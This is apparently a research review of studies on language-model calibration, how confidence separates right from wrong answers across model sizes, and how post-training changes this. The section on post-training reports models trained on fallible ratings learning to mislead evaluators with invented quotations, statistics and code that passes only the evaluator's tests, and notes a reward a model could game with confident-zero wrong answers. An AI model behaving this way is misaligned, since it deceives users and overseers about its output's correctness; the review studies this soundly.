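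| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.083 | 0.043 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.079 | 0.050 | 0.752 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.733 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.002 | 0.058 | 0.773 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.820 |

All four forecasters without special training had worse Brier scores than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, because the probabilities they stated were far too low. They still ranked the hypotheses much better than chance, and Opus 5 had twice the resolution of Qwen3 without reasoning. Opus 5's Brier score was 0.056 better than Qwen3's, with about 0.031 of the gain coming from calibration and 0.025 from resolution, so the stronger model was also better at separating true hypotheses from false ones.

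Nearly all of Opus 5's advantage in resolution over Qwen3 with reasoning came from the questions about genetic links, where Opus 5 scored 0.057 and Qwen3 scored 0.017. In the other two domains, the gap was less than 0.006. The genetic questions came from a public catalogue of published findings, so a better memory of the literature may have helped Opus 5, though GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 0.032 on them. Opus 5 and Qwen3 differ in developer and training as well as scale, so these results don't isolate the effect of size.

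Igoe and colleagues also trained the classifier on two of the domains and tested it on the third. This kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in the miscalibration term from training on all three, but almost none of the improvement in resolution (10%, 0% and −7%). In a new domain, then, training mostly helped the classifier set its probabilities at the right level rather than tell which hypotheses were more likely to be true. Igoe and colleagues point out that calibration may have transferred so well because half of the hypotheses in every domain were supported.

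### Resolution on prediction markets

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. The models saw only the question and stated a probability. About half of the questions had outcomes from mid-2025 or later, which the researchers treated as too recent for the models to have learned. On these questions, a forecaster who always stated the base rate would have scored 0.216.

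The four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.210, and the 7B version scored 0.234, which is worse than the base rate. The 32B model was clearly better than the 7B model, with a 95% interval of 0.014 to 0.035 for the difference. But newer Claude models were no better than older ones, and Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1.

Li and colleagues published the full split only for Opus:

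| Opus | Earlier events | Later events |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration term | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty term | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

The Brier score was better on the later events even though resolution was lower. Opus was better calibrated on them, and the outcomes were less evenly balanced, which lowered the uncertainty term. A reader comparing only the Brier scores would think Opus was better at predicting events it could not have read about.

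For the other models, resolution must be at least the amount by which the model's Brier score beats the base rate's, apart from small binning errors, because miscalibration can't be negative. This minimum is about 0.03 for most of the Claude models, only 0.006 for Qwen2.5 32B, and zero for the 7B model. The 7B model's resolution might have been as high as the larger model's but hidden by worse calibration, so this comparison can't show whether size improved discrimination.

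### The missing study

A proper test of the claim would use many sizes of one model family, the same statements for every size, false statements matched to the true ones for plausibility, and a full split of the score into miscalibration, resolution and uncertainty. No published study appears to combine all four. Shen tests many sizes and includes misconceptions, but reports only accuracy for the fixed options. Srey and colleagues test several sizes in each family, but their true statements are often more likely as text than the false ones. Igoe and colleagues report the full split, but for a different task and without a range of sizes.

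*Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) comes closest to the scoring this question needs. It reports Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score for four frontier models on questions that test recall, in domains such as climate, commodities and economics. The overall Brier scores were 0.085 for GPT-5.5, 0.089 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.103 for Opus 4.7 and 0.139 for Sonnet 4.6. But the models come from three companies that don't disclose model sizes, so the differences can't be attributed to scale.

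Researchers could run most of the missing study with existing materials. They could test the Qwen2.5 family on the 476 cleaned TruthfulQA pairs, using P(True) or the likelihood contrast as the confidence signal. With 476 pairs, the margin of error on the share that a model orders correctly is about 4 percentage points, which should be small enough to detect a large effect of model size. They would also need new pairs, written after the models were trained, to check whether the models had seen the test during training, and they would have to exclude any model used to match the pairs for plausibility.

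## Do larger models know better which of their own answers are wrong?

Larger models choose true statements over popular misconceptions more often than smaller ones do, but published results conflict on whether they are also better at spotting their own mistakes. In one study, the confidence percentages stated by gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters, separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than those of any smaller open model. In another, its P(True), the probability it assigned to its own answer being true, was no better than chance at separating them.

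### Which signals improve with size

The evidence that self-assessment improves with size comes partly from *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026). They tested seven models that reason in writing before they answer, using three sets of hard questions in science, logic and academic subjects. For each answer, they divided the number of hedging words in the reasoning, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", by one more than the number of checking phrases, such as "let me check". A high ratio suggests that the model raised doubts and left them unresolved. Their main score combines this ratio with the model's stated confidence.

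The AUROC of the combined score rose with size across the four open models. The table shows each signal's average AUROC over the three question sets. The signal in the last column is how far ten sampled answers differ in meaning.

| Model | Combined score | Stated confidence | Hedging ratio | Disagreement among samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
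| gpt-oss-20b | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

Almost all of the improvement came from stated confidence. The hedging ratio was about as informative for the smallest model as for a model thirty times larger, and disagreement among samples became only slightly more informative with size. The comparison covers four models from two families, so the differences may also reflect how each developer trained its models. The questions mostly require reasoning, so the results are weak evidence about factual recall.

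Kapikiran and colleagues found no improvement with size using P(True). For gpt-oss-120b, the AUROC of P(True) was between 0.50 and 0.51 on all three of their question sets, compared with 0.67 to 0.71 for a Gemma 4 model with about 4 billion parameters. Yet on medical exam questions, the token probabilities of gpt-oss-120b's answers had an AUROC of 0.74, the highest for any model and signal in the study. These probabilities therefore contained information about the model's errors that P(True) did not capture. One possible reason is that P(True) reads the probability of a single letter, which may work poorly for a model trained to reason before it answers.

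### A score based on decisions

*BAS* reports that larger and more accurate models generally have more reliable confidence. It tested twelve models on SimpleQA, medical exam questions and competition mathematics, and asked for a confidence percentage with each answer. Its main measure, the Behavioral Alignment Score, is based on a user's choice between accepting an answer and doing without one.

Suppose a user accepts an answer only if its stated confidence is at least t. A right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs t/(1 − t) points, and declining earns nothing. This penalty makes t the break-even confidence. The score averages the result over all thresholds from 0 to 1. An answer with stated confidence x is accepted only at thresholds up to x, so a right answer earns x points and a wrong one earns

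−∫₀ˣ t/(1 − t) dt = x + ln(1 − x).

A wrong answer scores −0.19 at 50% confidence, −1.40 at 90% and −3.62 at 99%. If the true probability of being right is q, the expected score is

qx + (1 − q)(x + ln(1 − x)) = x + (1 − q) ln(1 − x),

which is highest when x equals q. This makes it a proper scoring rule, although here a higher score is better. Like any such rule, it reflects accuracy and calibration as well as discrimination.

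On SimpleQA, all twelve models scored below zero, so a user would have done better to ignore them. Llama 3.3 70B scored lower than gpt-oss-120b (−2.97 against −0.66), even though it answered more questions correctly (19% against 12%). When the prompt asked for three candidate answers with a probability for each, Llama's score rose to −0.25. Its accuracy and its ranking of answers by confidence hardly changed, so nearly all of the gain came from less extreme overconfidence.

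*BAS* also reports a measure based on ranking, the area under the risk–coverage curve. To calculate it, researchers sort the answers from most to least confident, find the error rate among the top answers at every level of coverage, and average these rates. More accurate models did better on this measure too, but they would have done so even with random confidence figures, because a random order gives an expected error rate equal to the model's overall error rate at every level of coverage. Subtracting the reported average from the overall error rate gives a rough idea of how much the confidence figures helped on SimpleQA.

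| Model | Error rate | Average error rate when sorted by confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| Mistral Large | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The margins of error are about 0.04, so the three Mistral models show no clear trend with size. The two models with the largest differences both reason before answering. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, was also among the least accurate of the twelve. The comparison is rough because the largest possible difference depends on accuracy, but it gives little reason to think that larger models were better at ranking their answers to factual questions.

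Recalibration supports the same conclusion. *BAS* recalibrated the confidence percentages that five models gave on SimpleQA, and their scores rose to nearly zero. Llama 3.3 scored 0.024, while a model that is right 19.4% of the time and always states 19.4% would score about 0.020. None of the five clearly scored higher than it would have by stating its overall accuracy for every answer.

### A plateau from 7 billion parameters

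Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, studied what happens when a model answers a question and then sees that other models disagree. Changing the answer does harm only if the first answer was right, so filtering out harmful changes requires predicting whether it was. Hu therefore measured how well stated confidence, token probabilities, internal states and other signals predicted this, and reported the AUROC of the best one.

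| Qwen2.5 model | AUROC of the best signal |
|---|---|
| 1.5B | about 0.5 |
| 7B | 0.78 |
| 14B | 0.73–0.77 |
| 32B | 0.76–0.83 |
| 72B | 0.81 on ARC, 0.67 on TruthfulQA |

Self-assessment improved between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters but hardly changed above that. Stated confidence alone was much less informative in Shen's tests of the same model family, where it never scored above 0.66.

The figures for the small models are uncertain. In a separate comparison of signals, Hu gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model an AUROC of 0.72 on ARC and 0.73 on TruthfulQA, far above chance. Elsewhere, Hu gives the 7-billion-parameter model 0.89 and 0.68. If the higher figures for the smallest model are right, AUROC may have improved little with size at first.

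The tests may have been too small to detect a moderate change within the plateau. With 200 questions per test, a model that gets 92% right, as Qwen2.5 14B did on ARC in Shen's study, would make only about 16 errors. An AUROC based on 16 errors has a margin of error of at least ±0.10, and real differences between the 7B and 72B models could easily be that large.

Agreement among samples showed no improvement with model size either. With six samples per question, its AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.57 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.53 for the 14-billion-parameter model. Increasing the number of samples to 24 raised the larger model's AUROC only to 0.57.

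### A medical test with too few errors

In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote 45 short, fictional patient histories and asked models whether each patient's cognitive problems were more likely due to Alzheimer's disease or depression. Each history came with three versions of the prompt. Excluding the cases designed to have no clear answer left 108 trials per model.

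| Model | Accuracy | Approximate number of errors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 71.3% | 31 | 0.644 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 94.4% | 6 | 0.873 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96.3% | 4 | 0.786 |
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 6 | 0.919 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 0 | undefined |

Nazzal concludes that newer or stronger models do not necessarily have more informative confidence. For example, GPT-4.1 mini was more accurate than GPT-4.1 nano but had a lower AUROC. However, GPT-4.1 mini's AUROC is based on only four errors, so its margin of error is about ±0.2 even if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because each history appeared three times. In the main test of GPT-4.1 nano, five of its seven errors came from three histories, all of which mixed moderate signs of Alzheimer's with signs of depression. The only clear difference in the table is that GPT-5 nano did worse than GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5.

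GPT-5.5 made no errors, so we can't test whether its confidence was lower on wrong answers. Its average confidence was 79% and its Brier score was 0.063. Without errors, the uncertainty and resolution terms of the Brier score are both zero, so the entire score is due to underconfidence.

### How the results could fit together

The choice of signal could explain much of the disagreement. Small models tend to state a similar high percentage for almost every answer, which leaves larger ones plenty of room to improve. Other signals, such as the hedging ratio of Qwen3 4B, may be informative even in small models. On this view, larger models are better at reporting information that smaller models also have but do not put into their percentages. Some of the evidence does not fit this view. Plaut and colleagues found that the AUROC of token probabilities rose strongly with accuracy across 14 models,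 and in Hu's ladder even the smallest model's best signal was near chance.

How well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones also depends on the task, so studies of different tasks can rank models quite differently. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered exam questions, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.77. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, it had to pick out the text that a seventeen-year-old had written, and it was significantly more confident when wrong than when right. Grok 4.5 and a 2024 version of GPT-4o showed the same pattern, while Claude Fable 5 was slightly more confident when right.

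Accurate models make few errors on easy questions, so their AUROC estimates vary a lot by chance. In any study of model size, the largest models therefore have the least reliable estimates unless the researchers add harder questions. Harder questions change the task, so every model has to answer them for the comparison to be fair.

### Thirty-three models on one exam

The broadest comparison using one confidence signal and one set of questions is Cacioli's May 2026 atlas, in which 33 models stated their confidence in their answers to MMLU questions. Accuracy ranged from 39% for Gemma 3 1B to 95% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Opus 4.6.

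The least accurate model had the lowest AUROC, and one of the two most accurate had the highest. But the differences between models in the same family suggest that size has only a small effect.

| Family | Models, from smaller to larger | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 0.498, 0.528, 0.505, 0.565 |
| gpt-oss | 20B, 120B | 0.793, 0.800 |
| Qwen | 80B, 235B | 0.637, 0.621 |
| GPT-5.4 | nano, mini, full | 0.582, 0.651, 0.649 |
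| Claude 4.5 | Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | 0.767, 0.795, 0.798 |

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of the GPT-5.4 and Claude models, so the table orders them by how the companies position them. Gemma 3's AUROC rose by less than 0.07 with a 27-fold increase in size, and gpt-oss-20b scored much higher than the full GPT-5.4. The 80-billion-parameter Qwen model in the table doesn't reason before answering. A reasoning version of the same size scored 0.745, so reasoning, or the training that goes with it, made a much larger difference than increasing the size to 235 billion parameters.

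Cacioli also sorted the questions into six subject groups. Averaged over the models, AUROC was highest for applied and professional subjects such as law and medicine, at 0.750. It was 0.703 for factual recall, 0.697 for social and moral questions, 0.688 for the humanities, 0.662 for natural science and 0.655 for formal reasoning. After correction for multiple comparisons, the applied subjects scored reliably higher than every group except factual recall, and no other differences were reliable. The applied subjects also had the lowest average accuracy, 83%, so easier questions don't explain their higher AUROC. Cacioli suggests that a model either remembers a point of law or doesn't, whereas in a formal problem it can take plausible steps towards a wrong answer, but the study did not test this explanation.

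A single model's profile across subjects is much less reliable than the average, because most models make few errors in each subject group. GLM-5 had an AUROC of 0.818 for the humanities (95% interval 0.706 to 0.972), but this was based on three errors. GPT-5.4's AUROC for formal reasoning was 0.539 (0.452 to 0.631), so its confidence there may have been useless or moderately informative. When Cacioli split the questions into random halves, the models' overall AUROCs had a correlation of 0.87 between the halves, but the profiles of individual models had a typical correlation of only 0.16.

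The form of the confidence question matters here too. Twenty of the models had also taken a test in which they chose, after each answer, whether to keep or withdraw it. Their AUROCs on that test did not correlate with those in the atlas. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its right answers there, yet its confidence percentages on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.769.

### Fewer confident errors or more doubt about errors

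AUROC can rise from one model to the next even if the newer model is no better at assigning low confidence to its wrong answers. Suppose an older model answers 100 questions and gives each answer either high or low confidence. The table shows two possible successors.

| | Older model | Successor that corrects confident errors | Successor that doubts more errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, high confidence | 70 | 90 | 70 |
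| Wrong, high confidence | 24 | 4 | 12 |
| Wrong, low confidence | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The successor in the middle column answers 20 more questions correctly. Its confidence in the mistakes it still makes is no lower, but most of them are mistakes in which the older model already had low confidence. If it had corrected the same proportion of high-confidence and low-confidence errors, its AUROC would still be 0.60. The successor in the last column answers no more questions correctly than the older model but assigns low confidence to 12 more of its errors.

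Only the last column shows better self-monitoring, but the model in the middle column may be more useful. If a user accepts every high-confidence answer, 4 of 94 are wrong with the middle column's model and 12 of 82 with the last column's.

To tell the two kinds of improvement apart, Cacioli examined how a model handled the questions its predecessor had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence.

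| Models | Confident errors by the earlier model | Share corrected | Average change in confidence on those still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B | 321 | 82.6% | −2.7 points |
| Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 | 80 | 35.0% | −7.9 points |
| Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.7 | 80 | 45.0% | −6.6 points |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 66 | 37.9% | +0.2 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1 to V3.2 | 160 | 37.5% | −2.0 points |
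| DeepSeek V3.2 to R1 | 135 | 47.4% | −1.8 points |

Gemma's gain came mainly from correcting confident errors. Gemma 4 also got 32 questions wrong that Gemma 3 had got right, with an average confidence of 91%. A user who saw one of Gemma 4's wrong answers would have had hardly more warning that it was wrong than with Gemma 3.

Opus 4.5 was less confident than Opus 4.1 both on the questions it still got wrong and on those it corrected, where average confidence fell from 86% to 78%. Part of the change was therefore a general loss of confidence on questions that were hard for Opus 4.1. An equal fall on every question would have left AUROC unchanged, but AUROC rose, so confidence must have separated right answers from wrong ones better overall.

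Opus 4.7 made almost as many errors as Opus 4.1 (80 versus 86), and its average confidence in its 31 new errors was only 72%. Its higher AUROC is therefore hard to attribute to greater knowledge.

Choosing questions on which the earlier model was confident could by itself produce a fall in confidence, because some of that confidence was due to chance and a second model would tend to give less extreme figures. This can't explain much of the Opus result, since the same selection produced almost no change between Opus 4.5 and 4.7. Self-monitoring in this family seems to have improved once and then stayed level, with AUROCs of 0.798, 0.806 and 0.792 for Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7.

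### Allowing for how much a model knows

Psychologists have a way to separate self-monitoring from skill at the underlying task, provided the task has two possible answers. Suppose a model judges whether sentences are positive or negative. Its hit rate H is the share of positive sentences it calls positive, and its false-alarm rate F is the share of negative sentences it calls positive. Its sensitivity is

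d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a normal curve. For example, a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% give a d′ of about 2.

Sensitivity (d′) limits how informative confidence can be. In the standard model, each sentence produces a noisy internal signal, whose sign determines the answer and whose distance from zero determines the confidence. With a d′ of 1, an observer that uses this signal perfectly gets 69% right and has an AUROC of about 0.66; with a d′ of 2, it gets 84% right and has an AUROC of about 0.80. A larger model could therefore have a higher AUROC on such a task simply because it is better at the task, without making better use of its signal.

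Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings a model gave. Dividing it by the model's actual d′ gives a measure of efficiency. A ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings use all the information behind the answers, and a lower ratio means some of it is lost.

In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) calculated this ratio for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, with 10,000 to 20,000 trials for each combination of model and task.

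For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the ratio did not differ significantly between tasks, but AUROC did, and it varied with d′. Across the nine combinations, the rank correlation between AUROC and d′ was 0.9. In one comparison, AUROC and the ratio gave opposite results. Mistral used its information more efficiently when classifying speech and writing than DeepSeek did when judging sentiment, but Mistral had the lower AUROC because its task was harder for it. But when different models did the same task, AUROC and the ratio mostly agreed.

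The method doesn't work for open questions such as "Where was this composer born?" because they don't have two fixed answers from which to calculate d′, and they have no equivalent of a false alarm. Researchers can treat "right" and "wrong" as the two categories and use the confidence figure as the response, but then d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of confidence against correctness. As Cacioli explains in the study of four open models described earlier, this forces the ratio close to 1 however good or bad the self-monitoring is. The remaining variation reflects the shapes of the confidence distributions for right and wrong answers. Cacioli used the ratio in an earlier version of the study but later abandoned it.

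### Information about correctness

Cacioli's replacement works for any kind of question. It is the log-score version of normalised resolution, and it divides the information that confidence provides about correctness by the entropy of correctness. For Forecaster B, this information ratio is 0.21/0.88, or 0.24.

The four models answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They answered each question at seven temperatures, which control how random the word choice is, giving 224,000 answers. Cacioli used the average log probability per token as the confidence signal and sorted its values into eight groups. Chance patterns inflate the measured information, so Cacioli shuffled the confidence values 2,000 times to estimate this error and subtracted it. The table shows the results at a temperature of 1.

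| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA AUROC | TriviaQA information ratio | Natural Questions information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B without post-training | 47.8% | 0.847 | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.0% | 0.792 | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.4% | 0.833 | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.7% | 0.760 | 0.151 | 0.108 |

On both question sets, the information ratio ranked the models in the same order as AUROC, a simpler measure.

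The differences would matter to someone who wanted only the more reliable answers. Keeping only the most confident half of each model's TriviaQA answers raises accuracy from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma and from 58.4% to 82.8% for the post-trained Llama. Llama answers fewer questions correctly overall, but it overtakes Gemma because its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

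Changing the temperature leaves the model itself, and so its knowledge, unchanged. Accuracy fell as the temperature rose, but between 0.3 and 1 the information ratio changed by less than 0.03 for the three post-trained models. For Llama without post-training, it changed by 0.10, and confidence became more informative as accuracy fell. Accuracy and self-monitoring can therefore vary separately, at least within one model.

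### Two corrections that changed the conclusions

In an earlier version of the four-model study, models that knew more seemed worse at judging which of their own answers were wrong, largely because the grader missed right answers inside longer sentences. Cacioli measured the grader's bias by checking 1,200 grades by hand.

The new grader also accepts any response that contains an accepted answer. Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 points, and its information ratio fell from 0.328 to 0.206. The old ratio may have been high partly because confidence predicted which answers the old grader would reject, since longer answers can differ in average token probability whether or not they are true.

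The rank correlation between accuracy and the information ratio weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA and is zero on Natural Questions. With only four models, random rankings would produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.80, positive or negative, a third of the time. The correlations could change again, because 18% of the answers that the new grader rejects are actually right, and this share is 2.4 times as high for the model with the most such errors as for the model with the fewest.

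The atlas had a different problem, which led to a false conclusion about size. The program that read the models' responses entered a confidence of 50 whenever it could not find a figure, as happened for 980 of gpt-oss-120b's 1,500 answers. The first version of the atlas treated these fillers as real confidence ratings and reported an AUROC of 0.530 for the model. Since gpt-oss-20b scored 0.793 with a sixth of the parameters, Cacioli inferred that training mattered more than scale. The second version leaves out the fillers, which raises the larger model's AUROC to 0.800, and withdraws the inference.

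The fillers hid the model's discrimination. They were about equally common among right and wrong answers, and the model had stated a real figure for only 35% of its answers. If each right answer is paired with each wrong one, both have a real figure in about 12% of pairs. The other 88% contain at least one filler and have an average AUROC of 0.50, provided the real figures were nearly all above 50. With an AUROC of 0.80 on the 12%, the total is 0.536, almost exactly the figure that Cacioli first published.

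The corrected figure is also imprecise. It is based on 518 answers, which aren't a random sample because the model stated its confidence more often in some subjects than in others.

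## Does post-training make models more truthful or more convincing?

Post-training changes how a model answers without changing its size, so it offers a more direct test of whether models learn to sound right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that they can. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a reward model to predict how people would rate an answer, then train the language model to write answers with high predicted ratings.

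### Training on approval

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One reward model was trained on people's judgements of such arguments, and a more general one on preferences from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' replies. In the second task, a DeepSeek model of the same size wrote short programs. It was rewarded when a program passed its two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually checked programs with only two or three simple tests.

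Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after this training, without knowing which were which. The 35 readers had three minutes per argument and could consult the passage. The 10 programming students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but it greatly affected the evaluators' judgments.

| | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
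|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the specific reward, evaluators made more errors than they would have by tossing a coin.

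Approving a wrong output raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while approving a right one raises approval and lowers error. If accuracy stayed exactly the same, changes in these rates give a rough estimate of where the extra approval went. By this estimate, all of the extra approval in programming went to wrong programs. With the general reward, about 8 of the 9 extra points went to wrong answers. With the specific reward, evaluators approved about 11 more wrong answers and about 5 fewer right ones per hundred outputs, so they became worse at telling right from wrong as well as more lenient.

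Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the earlier version's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, the invented evidence looked like real quotations and statistics, and the arguments contradicted themselves less often. The programs also became harder to read after training. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the earlier model's program.

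Wen and colleagues then repeated the training with a better reward, given only when the model chose the right answer or passed all the tests. This time accuracy improved. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the rate at which people accepted wrong outputs increased much less than before. Readers were often unsure about the new arguments, because the training had rewarded only the choice of answer. The programming students became more confident and better calibrated.

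This is good evidence that wrong answers become more convincing to people, which is the first reading of the claim. The better reward largely removed the effect, so the cause seems to be training on fallible ratings rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The experiment doesn't show that progress in general works this way. It kept the model's size and original training text fixed, so it didn't test what larger or newer models gain from changes to either. Neither task tests recall of facts. For the question-answering task, the paper lists the question and answer options as the model's input but not the passage, which left little room for accuracy to improve, though the model could still learn to argue better. The programming reward was designed to imitate a hurried evaluator, whereas developers can also train on full sets of tests and on checked answers.

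It is also unclear whether the models had any internal sign that their outputs were wrong. Wen and colleagues tried a classifier that had detected flawed programs almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write them. It did hardly better than chance on their own model, though a better classifier might have found such a sign.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related effect. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top rating, a 48% increase, but the responses also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). These measures cover only the text and its ratings, so they don't show how many false statements readers believed.

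### Calibration before and after post-training

The best-known finding about how post-training affects a model's confidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before post-training, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice options closely matched how often those options were right. After post-training, the match was clearly worse, although the report also credits post-training with better results on measures of factuality. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites the report as evidence that post-training can damage calibration even while accuracy improves.

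*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found the same pattern in six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. On MMLU, post-training raised average accuracy from 68% to 73% and average ECE from 0.06 to 0.22. Most of the increase in ECE remained when the post-trained models received a plain text prompt instead of the usual chat format, so the format was only a small part of the cause.

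The type of post-training seems to affect calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B and found that the original and one trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than one trained further on preferences between pairs of answers, using direct preference optimization. Imitation training still uses the log score, which is a proper scoring rule, whereas direct preference optimization does not use one.

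Post-training doesn't always increase calibration error. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested eight pairs of models on identifying what a user wants. After post-training, ECE rose in five pairs and fell in three. For Qwen2.5 7B, it fell from 0.173 to 0.066.

### Was discrimination lost too?

The higher ECE doesn't answer this question, because post-training could make a model more confident overall without changing how its answers rank by confidence. A single temperature adjustment could then correct the calibration, as it largely did for the post-trained model that Kadavath and colleagues tested in 2022.

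Some of the changes in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results are more extreme. After post-training, Gemma 3 4B got 42% of the questions wrong, and its ECE and Brier score were both about 0.42, which is what a model that was always 100% confident would score. (The paper describes scoring all four options, but an ECE this high is consistent only with scoring the confidence in the chosen answer.) Before post-training, the model's Brier score was 0.197. Using its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question would have scored 0.250, so its probabilities had a resolution of at least 0.05. After post-training, nearly all of its probabilities were close to 100%. Small differences between them, such as 99.9% versus 99.99%, may still have contained information about which answers were right. AUROC could have detected this, but the study reports only ECE and the Brier score.

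Srey and colleagues report calibration and discrimination for 12 models before and after post-training. Every version judged the same true and false statements. The table gives averages over all the models and eight languages for two signals, the paper's likelihood contrast and the version of P(True) that compares "True" with "False".

| Version | Contrast: ECE | Contrast: AUROC | P(True): ECE | P(True): AUROC |
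|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without post-training | 0.140 | 0.736 | 0.182 | 0.782 |
| Post-trained, plain text | 0.117 | 0.678 | 0.197 | 0.751 |
| Post-trained, chat format | 0.088 | 0.652 | 0.239 | 0.550 |

Both signals became worse at separating true statements from false ones, but with the contrast, ECE improved and the Brier score stayed at about 0.24.

With P(True), most of the loss in discrimination came from the chat format. The post-trained models had an AUROC of 0.751 with plain text and 0.550 with the chat format. They could still tell many true statements from false ones, but asking them in the usual chat format no longer showed this.

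Other results suggest that post-training often leaves the underlying information in place. In Cacioli's study of 224,000 answers, post-trained Llama 3 answered more trivia questions correctly than the original, and the AUROC of its token probabilities was only slightly lower. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction in the internal states of models without post-training that corresponds to their confidence. In all three model families tested, shifting the post-trained versions' internal states along the same direction changed their stated confidence. The paper suggests that post-trained models may still have the signal but fail to report it faithfully.

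Post-trained models may be overconfident partly because they are judging their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave post-trained models an answer, presented either as the model's own or as the user's, and asked how likely it was to be right. Confidence was higher when the answer was presented as the model's own, on average by 16 points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with verbal labels. Presenting the answer as the user's therefore improved calibration, but it would improve discrimination only if confidence fell more for wrong answers than for right ones.

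### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can also train models to state more accurate confidence figures. In reinforcement learning on checkable questions, a model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. If the reward depends only on correctness, training does not favor accurate confidence figures.

Adding the Brier score to the reward changes this. Suppose a model's answer is right with probability q and it states confidence x. If it earns one point for a right answer plus one minus the Brier penalty, its expected reward is

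q + 1 − (x − q)² − q(1 − q).

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence x equals q, the real chance of being right, where it is 1 + q². The model therefore does best by answering as accurately as it can and stating its real chance of being right. Without the point for correctness, the highest expected reward would be 1 − q(1 − q), which is the same for an answer that is certainly wrong as for one that is certainly right. A model could then get the full reward by giving wrong answers with 0% confidence.

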